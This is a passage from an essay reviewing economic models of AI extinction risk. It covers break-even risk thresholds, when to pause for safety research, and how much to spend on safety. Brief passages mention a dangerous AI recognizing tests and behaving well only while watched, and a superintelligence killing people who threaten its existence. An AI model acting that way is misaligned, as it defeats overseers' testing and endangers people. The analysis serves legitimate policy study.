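The biggest jump in the table comes from halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model. With a gamma of 3, the cutoff rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less as well-being nears its ceiling, but an extra year of life keeps its full value. An individual cares only about the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI, so someone whose annual risk of death from disease fell by half a percentage point would be no worse off if AI added an annual extinction risk of the same size.

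This effect alone accounts for most of the new cutoff. With discounting, the current death rate gives each person alive at the start the equivalent of 1/0.02 = 50 years of life, counting later generations. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so the planner would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction before counting any gain in wealth.

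The possible medical gains are the best argument in Jones's paper for someone who thinks the risk is high but worth taking. In the 2023 forecasting debate, the typical concerned participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20 percent. Even if all of that were extinction risk, it would be below the cutoff for a gamma of 2 or 3 if AI halved the death rate. Without the medical gains, it would be at least four times the cutoff. The typical skeptic's estimate of 0.12 percent is below every cutoff in the table.

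But halving the death rate would be an enormous achievement. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the cutoff would be about 9.7 percent for a gamma of 2 and 6.8 percent for a gamma of 3. Delays from slow drug trials matter less, since if the death rate halved only after 20 years, the cutoff for a gamma of 2 would fall from 29 to about 23 percent.

The argument also gets stronger when the planner cares more about the future, provided AI brings medical gains. Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1 percent to −0.45 percent and considers a singularity. Without medical gains, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent for a gamma of 2, because the future at stake is worth more. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that a more patient planner would give up more consumption to avoid extinction. But when AI also halves the death rate in Jones's model, the cutoff rises to 91 percent,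 because every later generation would live longer too and a patient planner gives those extra years nearly full weight.

I don't put much faith in a 91 percent cutoff or the reasoning behind it. Part of the effect comes from population growth, since fewer deaths with the same birth rate mean more people forever. Jones checks this with a version that has a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and the planner would still accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. On a person-affecting view, though, most of those extra years don't count, because they belong to people who may never exist.

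The model's choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it matters even more. Refusing AI means all later generations miss out on longer lives. If society could get the same medicine after 50 years of safety research, it would lose only 50 years of the benefit. For a patient planner, that loss is very small compared with the future that extinction would destroy.

### Is a chance of extinction the same as many separate deaths?

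The planner in Jones's paper considers a 10 percent chance of human extinction exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones acknowledges at the end of the paper that this could lower the cutoffs.

How much lower depends on how much worse extinction is. Suppose it is *k* times as bad, compared with carrying on without AI, as Jones's model implies. The cutoff becomes

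(*U*_AI − *U*₀) / (*U*_AI + (*k* − 1)*U*₀).

With a gamma of 2 and a halved death rate, the cutoff falls from 29 percent to about 17 percent if *k* is 2, and to 3.9 percent if *k* is 10. Without the medical gains, it falls from 4.9 percent to 0.5 percent if *k* is 10.

Jones's data can't determine *k*, because the $10 million figure is based on what individuals give up to reduce their own small risks of death in a world where their families and everyone else would survive. An optimist with a person-affecting view could reasonably set *k* close to 1. Someone who accepts the catastrophic asymmetry would set it far higher, and then even a doubling of life expectancy wouldn't justify much risk.

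### Should anyone bet everything?

Aaronson's willingness to risk a catastrophe also drew an objection based on the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to stake on a favorable bet. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even money on a coin that wins 75 percent of the time. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest expected winnings, but after ten tosses the gambler has a 94 percent chance of being broke. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler stakes half of the money each time, which makes it grow fastest in the long run.

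One objection is that nobody should stake everything on a bet, even when the odds are good. A society can try another drug if one fails, but it can't recover from a technology that kills everyone. The objection is especially serious if more bets of this kind will follow. Ten gambles, each with a one-in-three risk of extinction, have a combined risk of about 98 percent.

One reply is that the Kelly rule assumes a gambler who can choose how much to stake, expects many more bets, and wants the fastest long-run growth, which amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. A gambler who valued every dollar equally should instead stake everything on each toss. The rule also forbids even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. It therefore can't help a society decide whether to build AI if that society could also go extinct without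 AI, for example through an engineered pandemic.

Jones's first result also uses a logarithm, but the planner accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction because the model treats death as a large but finite loss. It gives death a value of zero and a year of life today a value of 6, whereas the Kelly gambler treats ruin as infinitely bad. For individual deaths, the evidence favors Jones's assumption, since people take slightly dangerous jobs for higher pay and would never do so if death were infinitely bad. This leaves open the earlier question of whether extinction is worse than the deaths it consists of.

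Another reply is that AI development is a series of small bets. Developers can release one system, observe the results and risk more on the next if nothing goes wrong. Wood's distinction between harm and ruin applies here too, because a 2 percent chance of losing everything is different from risking 2 percent of what one has. Small steps reduce the danger of ruin only if developers can learn something from earlier systems about the dangers of later ones.

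The point about repetition still holds despite both replies, because Jones's cutoffs apply to a single gamble with a single reward. A society that accepted a 4.9 percent risk for each of ten generations of AI would face a total risk of about 39 percent, and the later generations would add less and less to well-being as people approached the ceiling.

### What if life improves without AI?

Jones's first model also leaves out growth from other sources, so consumption never rises again once the planner switches the AI off. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* lets the economy grow at 2 percent a year whenever AI is not in use and spreads the risk over time.

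With a gamma just above 1, the planner now uses AI for 15 years instead of 37. At a risk of 1 percent a year, that lowers the total risk from about 31 to 14 percent. The planner stops sooner because AI adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and because extinction would also destroy the improvements people could have had without AI. With a gamma of 2 and a discount rate of 2 or 4 percent, the planner should not use AI at all, given the same growth and risk. Growth without AI makes less difference if AI makes the economy grow much faster than 10 percent.

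Houlden then considers a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming that AI would bring 30 percent growth. The pause increases total well-being only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is also low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. The gain is as much as 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future, while losses in other cases are around 0.4 percent. A planner with a higher gamma uses AI for a shorter time, so the pause removes less risk. The planner also uses a safer AI for longer, which offsets part of the safety gain.

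For longer pauses, Houlden assumes that safety work reduces the annual risk by 10 or 20 percent a year. At the slower rate, a five-year pause lowers the annual risk from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only when safety work was fast and either gamma or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code. It had stopped at a locally best answer and missed some cases where a pause was worthwhile. The original table therefore understates the case for waiting, even on the model's own assumptions.

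## How long is it worth waiting for safer AI?

Houlden's planner weighs a pause mainly in terms of income and survival, while Bostrom, in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, weighs it in years of life. He rejects the common comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because not developing AI isn't safe either, since people would go on dying of other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient immediately, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. The patient may still be better off waiting a while if a better surgeon is on the way.

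Bostrom's answer depends heavily on the person-affecting view he takes, which considers only people who already exist. His argument about astronomical waste, which counts future lives too, could justify a delay of millions of years. He also sets aside questions he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Launching now or never

The paper starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

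(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 percent. More generally, the cutoff is

1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Cutoff if life is as good as now | Cutoff if life is twice as good | Cutoff if life is ten times as good |
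| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because aging turns out to be hard to stop. The cutoff is then much lower unless life also gets much better, and nobody knows how much better it would get.

### Waiting for safety research

Society could also launch later. In the next version of the model, safety work removes a share *g* of the remaining risk each year, as in the earlier example of a five-year pause. Meanwhile 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 percent, die each year before the launch. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer for those who live to see it, but those who die miss it altogether. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

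(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) expresses the pace of safety work as a continuous rate. If the risk is already below this level, the best time to launch is now.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
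| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 12 months |

The best wait is short when safety work reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. If it removes 1 percent of the risk a year, a year's delay takes a 50 percent risk down to 49.5 percent, which doesn't make up for the 2.5 percent of people who die in the meantime. If it removes 99 percent a year, the first year of delay is well worth it, but there is little left to gain after that. The best wait is long when progress falls between these extremes, or when the starting risk is very high. With a starting risk of 80 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 14 years.

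The model's waits are too short, though, because its death rate is too high for the near future. Dividing 1 by 40 gives the right life expectancy but assumes the same death rate at every age. The actual yearly rate is 0.77 percent, less than a third as high, because most people are far from old age. Using the actual rate, and accounting for the aging of today's population, the wait from a 20 percent risk at 10 percent progress would be roughly ten years instead of eight months. The correction is smaller in the fuller versions below, where the hope of a better life is a second reason to hurry.

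### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. The table shows how long it is best to wait when safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

| Version of the model | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-years only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% yearly discount | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
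| Adding a life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding a diminishing value of life-years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting moves the launch later. The extra centuries of life lose much of their value because they lie mostly in the distant future, while a death at launch would come soon. The effect is large when safety work is slow. With a starting risk of 80 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, discounting lengthens the wait from 14 to 76 years.

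Society should launch earlier if life afterward would be better, but only up to a point, because no improvement helps people whom the launch kills. At 10 percent progress and a 3 percent discount rate, doubling the quality of life raises the risk at which society should launch from 15 to 25 percent. Even an infinitely good life would raise it only to 34 percent. If the improvement is big enough, a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, since impatient people want the better life soon. With life twice as good and a starting risk of 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 percent cuts the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 years.

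The last refinement applies risk aversion to years of life instead of consumption, which moves the launch later. Bostrom takes the degree of risk aversion from health economics, where a typical gamma is 0.26, which is fairly mild. Someone with this value would refuse a coin toss between doubling their discounted years of life and dying immediately, but would accept the gamble if the risk of death were below about 40 percent.

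The delays in the table also leave a lot of risk. In the final version, a society that starts with a 50 percent risk of AI killing everyone waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21 percent risk.

### Pausing once the system exists

So far, safety work has proceeded at a constant pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then probe the actual system, run it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. Progress then slows as the easier problems run out. In his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year from then on.

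Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until then. The risk is 39 percent when the system arrives, and a pause lowers it to 27 percent after 3.6 months and 20 percent after 1.3 years. Another year would lower it only to 19 percent, so the best pause is 1.3 years. If society could also speed up development, it would do best in this model to skip the five-year wait and still pause for 1.3 years at the end, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would then carry a risk of 26 percent instead of 20, but it would come five years sooner.

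The case for a short pause at the end is plausible, since nobody can test a system before it exists. But the pause's exact length depends on the assumed schedule. In many of the tables, the best pause is 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points when the assumed pace of safety work drops. Nobody has measured how fast that pace would really fall.

The best length for a pause also depends on how other dangers change. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause in the five-year example would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, because fewer people would die during the wait. He thinks the death rate is more likely to rise around that time, for example through new weapons, which would be a reason to keep the pause short.

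Bostrom's final refinement adds testing. He supposes that nobody knows the true risk and that seven levels from 1 to 99 percent are equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and its chance of failing equals its remaining risk. If AGI already exists, the average estimate is 40 percent by the first test. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent.

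With tests, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, rather than a fixed date. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because good results justify launching sooner. All this assumes that a dangerous system can't recognize a test and behave well until the test is over. Bostrom adds that tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing to delay when the results are bad.

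### A model in which early delay is worth more

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about when to pause. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the judgment of the AI Futures Project, a research group, this period would last 18 months at full speed, and the risk of catastrophe, here meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75 percent.

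The value of pausing for a month is

*mA* − *w*,

where *A* is the danger still ahead, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of living with the current model for that month. At the start, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so a one-month pause lowers the total risk from 75 to about 72 percent. Later months are worth less. After month 15.9 the value is negative, because the model that already exists is so dangerous to keep running that the exposure outweighs what the research would prevent. By contrast, a 12-month pause at the very start, with the computing power for capability research moved to safety, cuts the total risk from 75 to 15 percent.

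*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* mainly examines whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to limit the delay to 12 months, roughly the time a rival country would need to catch up. In the example, the ceiling is about 5 percent a month. Without safety research, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months the regulator has.

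If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At 69 percent, one policy can do so by spending the first year entirely on safety, then following the normal development path while putting all spare computing power into safety. This policy leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 percent and reduces the value customers get from AI services over five years by 13 percent. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. A rule that held capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would then raise it by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with each dangerous model.

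Most of the disagreement over timing comes from different assumptions about when AI is dangerous. Bostrom assumes that all the risk comes at launch, so keeping a finished system in the laboratory for a year adds no risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a model is dangerous for as long as it runs. The second assumption seems closer to the truth if researchers use the finished system for safety work, as Bostrom suggests, because they would have to run it.

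The papers also differ on when safety research is most productive. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety research is equally productive throughout, and everything researchers learn early still protects later models. If research became three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge became obsolete, the best time to start a year-long pause would move from the beginning to month 9.2. Even so, waiting until then would lower the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent, so starting too early would be a small mistake.

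Values explain less of the disagreement, even though only Bostrom counts deaths from disease during a delay. Under the other paper's assumptions about safety research, people in Bostrom's basic model would have a 25 percent chance of living 1,400 years without the early pause, or 350 expected years. With the pause, 2.5 percent of them would die during the extra year and the rest would have an 85 percent chance of living that long, for about 1,160 expected years. Someone who shares Bostrom's values but accepts those assumptions should therefore want the early pause.

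### Objections to counting only life-years

Bostrom also posted his paper on a forum, where many readers objected to its ethics. Jan Kulveit predicted that people would quote a narrow calculation to support a vague feeling that faster is better, even though the paper says it doesn't support any particular policy. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He considers it useful to work out what each ethical theory implies, because someone unsure about ethics could give weight to several theories in a "moral parliament". He thinks the person-affecting view could be one of them, though he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth.

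The commenter habryka replied that the paper's choice of theory had already determined its answer, and that the paper often omits the condition that one accepts that theory. Its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without qualification. The title and abstract do say that the paper considers only existing people, but a reader who remembers only the analogy will miss that human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which a patient's death in surgery does not.

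The same commenter asked what the argument would have meant for earlier generations. In the now-or-never calculation, a 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years equals 70 expected years, which is more than 40. Earlier generations would have had to bet humanity's survival on any elixir with those odds, and they would probably have lost.

Kulveit also pointed out that living people want things that life-years don't measure, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors waiting, but concern for aging parents favors speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He said the wish for humanity to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. His answer about family is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but his answer about humanity doesn't meet the objection, because the people who have this wish are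 alive now.

Even a weak wish of this kind lengthens the wait. One reader reran the basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 percent. In this model, a decade's delay reduces life expectancy so little that almost any other reason for caution can justify it.

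Some commenters doubted that people care much about the distant future. One cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly. Habryka replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy. Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they serve current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a 10 percent sacrifice falls far short of giving equal weight.

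One reader had a separate objection to the 97 percent figure. In a footnote, the paper lets the probability of doom also mean the expected share of people who die. The reader noted that the now-or-never calculation would then favor killing 97 percent of humanity for certain to give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, since 0.03 × 1,400 = 42. The reader considered a 97 percent chance of extinction even worse, because the surviving 3 percent could at least have descendants.

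Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to say that the calculation shows a 97 percent risk to be acceptable. It shows only that average life expectancy would rise, which some opponents of AI had denied, and it does not account for how unequally people would share the gain. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not, even if the numbers are the same.

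Bostrom also admitted that he chose the 1,400-year lifespan somewhat arbitrarily. Even in the basic timing model, with a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress, a million-year lifespan shortens the best wait only from 9.4 to 9.1 years, because people who die at launch lose the longer life too. One commenter was wrong to think that a million years would make an immediate launch best in nearly every case. The best wait would change far more, to 19.5 years, if AI added only 20 years to people's lives.

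## How much caution does a small risk still justify?

Someone who decides to go ahead with AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones uses a growth model to estimate how much risk AI's benefits are worth. In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones assumes that people will build AI and estimates how much they should spend to reduce the danger. He starts with a 1 percent chance of extinction in about ten years and counts only people alive now.

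Avoiding such a risk is worth $100,000 to each American. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, because avoiding the risk protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the $100,000 comes to roughly 6 to 12 percent of GDP a year. Growiec and Prettner consider a 1 percent risk of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent risk 50 years later. With a gamma of 1, their planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid both. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the money removes the whole risk.

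### Jones's spending rule

People should spend on safety until another dollar would do them as much good as consumption. If they spend *x* and consume *c*, that point comes when

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *V*,

where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption, −*δ*′(*x*) is how much one more unit of spending lowers the risk, and *V* is the discounted well-being people have ahead of them. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives

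*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η* (eta), is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones considers an *η* of at least 0.01 plausible. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1 percent × 180 = 1.8 percent, which suggests spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

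In the full model's baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. Under these added assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though in a third of the runs it was zero.

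These results fail the test that the paper starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to compare ten years of safety with one year of lost consumption.

If the cost is counted for all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case falls to zero, because the first dollar would bring only about 42 cents of benefit. Spending would be worthwhile if the initial risk were above about 2.4 percent, or if spending a year's GDP removed more than 80 percent of the removable risk instead of half. By a rough recalculation, spending nothing would be best in about five in six simulated cases. The simple lower bound also falls, from 1.8 to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year.

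That lower bound is still around $56 billion a year. It differs from the corrected baseline because the two make different assumptions about how effective the first dollars are. With a constant *η* of 0.01, going from $1 billion to $2 billion removes as much risk as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, whereas in the full model the second step removes about 100 times as much as the first. Early money in a neglected field probably does more good than later money, which favors the simple rule at low levels of spending, although nobody has measured *η*.

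### The Covid comparison

Jones also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. At the same ratio, a 1 percent risk would justify giving up about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years.

Jones doesn't rely heavily on this comparison, partly because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent also describes people who died, whereas the benefit of the economic sacrifice was only the deaths it prevented. The economist Danial Lashkari adds, in his slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, that the costs of fighting Covid were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points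 out that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, whereas a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone and so has a weaker incentive to pay.

### An ordinary government budget

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar recommendation with the method governments already use for road safety. They propose about $400 billion of American spending over a decade to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, and assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

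That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, which brings the total to $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the program's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

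The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points, which they support only by arguing that it is a low bar. Also, most of the money would go to biological defenses, while AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. On the same conservative assumptions, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Even the typical skeptic in the 2023 forecasting debate, who estimated the risk at 0.12 percent, could accept that spending if it removed about an eightieth of the risk.

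Shulman and Thornley don't extend the argument to every precaution. They say very cautious regulation of technology, for example, could burden living people too heavily by depriving them of cures and better products.

### What people spend now

Actual spending is much lower than any of these recommendations, though estimates vary with what they include. The funders in the summer 2026 *ai safety funder bulletin* gave about $0.55 billion in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include some money twice, because funders give to one another, and exclude government and company budgets. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition and estimates philanthropic funding in 2025 at $0.22 billion.

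Companies' safety budgets could be large, but Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is about 170 times what the funders expect to give in 2026.

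The gap doesn't mean anyone could usefully spend $310 billion next year. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, donors have $6.84 billion a year available for AI safety from 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in the first year and can't absorb the full amount until 2033. These limits are a guess about how fast a field can train people and build organizations. If the guess is roughly right, the sensible response to a small risk is to expand safety work steadily for several years.

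### Would the money work?

An optimist can accept the value of life in these calculations and still doubt that safety research achieves much. That doubt is a strong objection to spending 8 percent of GDP but a weak one to spending $1.8 billion. At $10 million per life, $1.8 billion is worth spending if it saves 180 Americans in expectation, which it would do by lowering the risk of extinction by about one in 1.9 million.

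Using a lower value of life doesn't change the result much. Chevalier's figure of about $750,000 comes from asteroid defense, where the United States spent up to $3 billion to cut the risk over ten years by roughly 1.2 in 100,000. At that value, $1.8 billion must lower the risk from AI by 0.0007 percentage points to be worth spending, which is still less than a thousandth of a 1 percent risk.

A tougher standard is to compare safety spending with the best global health charities, which save a life for about $5,000, according to a commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a 2025 post by Impatient_Longtermist. Those charities could save 360,000 people with $1.8 billion. If we count everyone in the world, spending the same amount on safety would do as much good only if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.0044 percentage points, or a 230th of a 1 percent risk.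 A donor who doubts that safety research can do this should give to malaria prevention instead, but that doubt doesn't justify dropping precautions that cost little.

### Can people buy safety without slowing AI?

Many optimists support funding safety research but oppose a pause. Lashkari doubts that the two are so separate, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. Gans goes further and writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. He thinks this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

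Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a middle course, using the same kind of scenario as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. An AI company normally devotes 50 percent of its computing power to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. In the middle course, it moves some of the customers' share to safety research, especially early on, so that new capabilities still arrive on schedule. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 25 to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers that probability by less than one additional percentage point.

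If the same policy removed a similar share of a 1 percent risk, it would be worth about $44,000 to each American, probably far more than two months of AI services. This result depends on assumed returns to safety research, though. In Gan's baseline, slowing capability research costs customers less than taking computing power from them once that research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's computing power. At least 73 percent of one leading company's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. An optimist who wants safety at the lowest cost might therefore have to accept some delay.

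Gans also doubts the case for fearing superintelligence. In the version he criticizes, a superintelligence kills people because they threaten its existence. He argues that people wouldn't threaten something so valuable to them, so it would have no reason to kill them while it remained useful. But people often replace useful machines with better ones, and an AI could also be dangerous because of a goal unrelated to its own survival. Gans wants more focus on people who use AI to do harm. Vaccines and disease monitoring would help limit such harm without slowing AI.

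### What a low estimate supports

The table shows how much various precautions must achieve to be worthwhile. The spending figures are based on a value of $10 million per life and include only Americans. The delay figures include only deaths and are based on the assumption that AI would avert a tenth of them.

| Precaution | Reduction in extinction risk needed | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.12% risk |
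| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending $1.8 billion once | 0.00005 points | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| Spending $10 billion over a decade | 0.0003 points | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years | 0.085 points | 8.5% | 71% |
| Delaying AI by one year | 0.077 points | 7.7% | 64% |
| Spending 8.1% of GDP a year for ten years | 0.69 points | 69% | More than all of it |
| Delaying AI by ten years | 0.77 points | 77% | More than all of it |

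At either estimate, it makes sense to spend much more on safety research, and to fund testing, incident reporting and defenses against engineered diseases. These cost so little per person that even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe justifies them. The typical skeptic has little reason to support the other measures in the table, unless a one-year delay would remove most of the risk.

For someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, the decision about a short delay is closer. They could reasonably oppose a one-year delay that would remove only a fiftieth of the risk, but not one that would remove a tenth. A ten-year delay would have to remove more than three quarters of the risk to be worthwhile, which is a lot to expect unless safety research makes steady progress throughout.

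## Can small or unknowable probabilities be set aside?

A break-even threshold is useful only to someone willing to act on an estimate. Some optimists aren't, because they think either that the probability of catastrophe is too small to matter or that nobody knows what it is. Their critics see both reasons as ways of ignoring the worst outcome.

### Pascal's mugging

In a puzzle that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging," a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic if the victim refuses. The victim doesn't believe the threat but can't be certain it is false. If the victim puts its probability at one in 10^20, the stranger can threaten 10^23 people, which makes the expected loss 1,000 lives. The stranger can always name a bigger number, so someone who simply multiplies probabilities by losses has to pay. A government that reasoned this way could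 be controlled by anyone who made a large enough threat.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because not believing risks an eternity in hell. Counting everyone who might ever live makes the loss so large that the probability of extinction hardly matters.

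The objection works well against some arguments for caution. On the impersonal view, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and nobody could ever tell whether a policy had done that. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction saves eight expected lives, so a delay would have to lower the risk by much more to be worthwhile.

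But estimates of several percent are far higher than the probability that the mugger's threat is real. Even the typical skeptic's 0.12 percent is about one in 830. Americans have a lower yearly risk of dying on the roads, roughly 1 in 8,500, and people still consider seat belts a sensible precaution. One person's donation to safety research may well change the risk by less than one in a billion, but small contributions can add up, as votes do in a national election.

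One way to resist the mugger is to ignore all probabilities below some cutoff. But a developer could then divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below the cutoff, which is Vredenburgh's problem. Capping the possible loss is better, because the mugger then can't make up for the victim's disbelief by naming a bigger number. If the worst possible loss is eight billion lives at $10 million each, a threat with a probability of one in 10^20 has an expected loss of less than a tenth of a cent. Under the same cap, a 1 percent risk of extinction still has an expected loss of $800 trillion.

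### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that no estimate of extinction risk from AI has a sound basis, and it would apply even if all the estimates were large. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Scientists can combine the record of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one will occur. Extinction from AI has no such record or theory, so forecasters have to rely on judgment, and they disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

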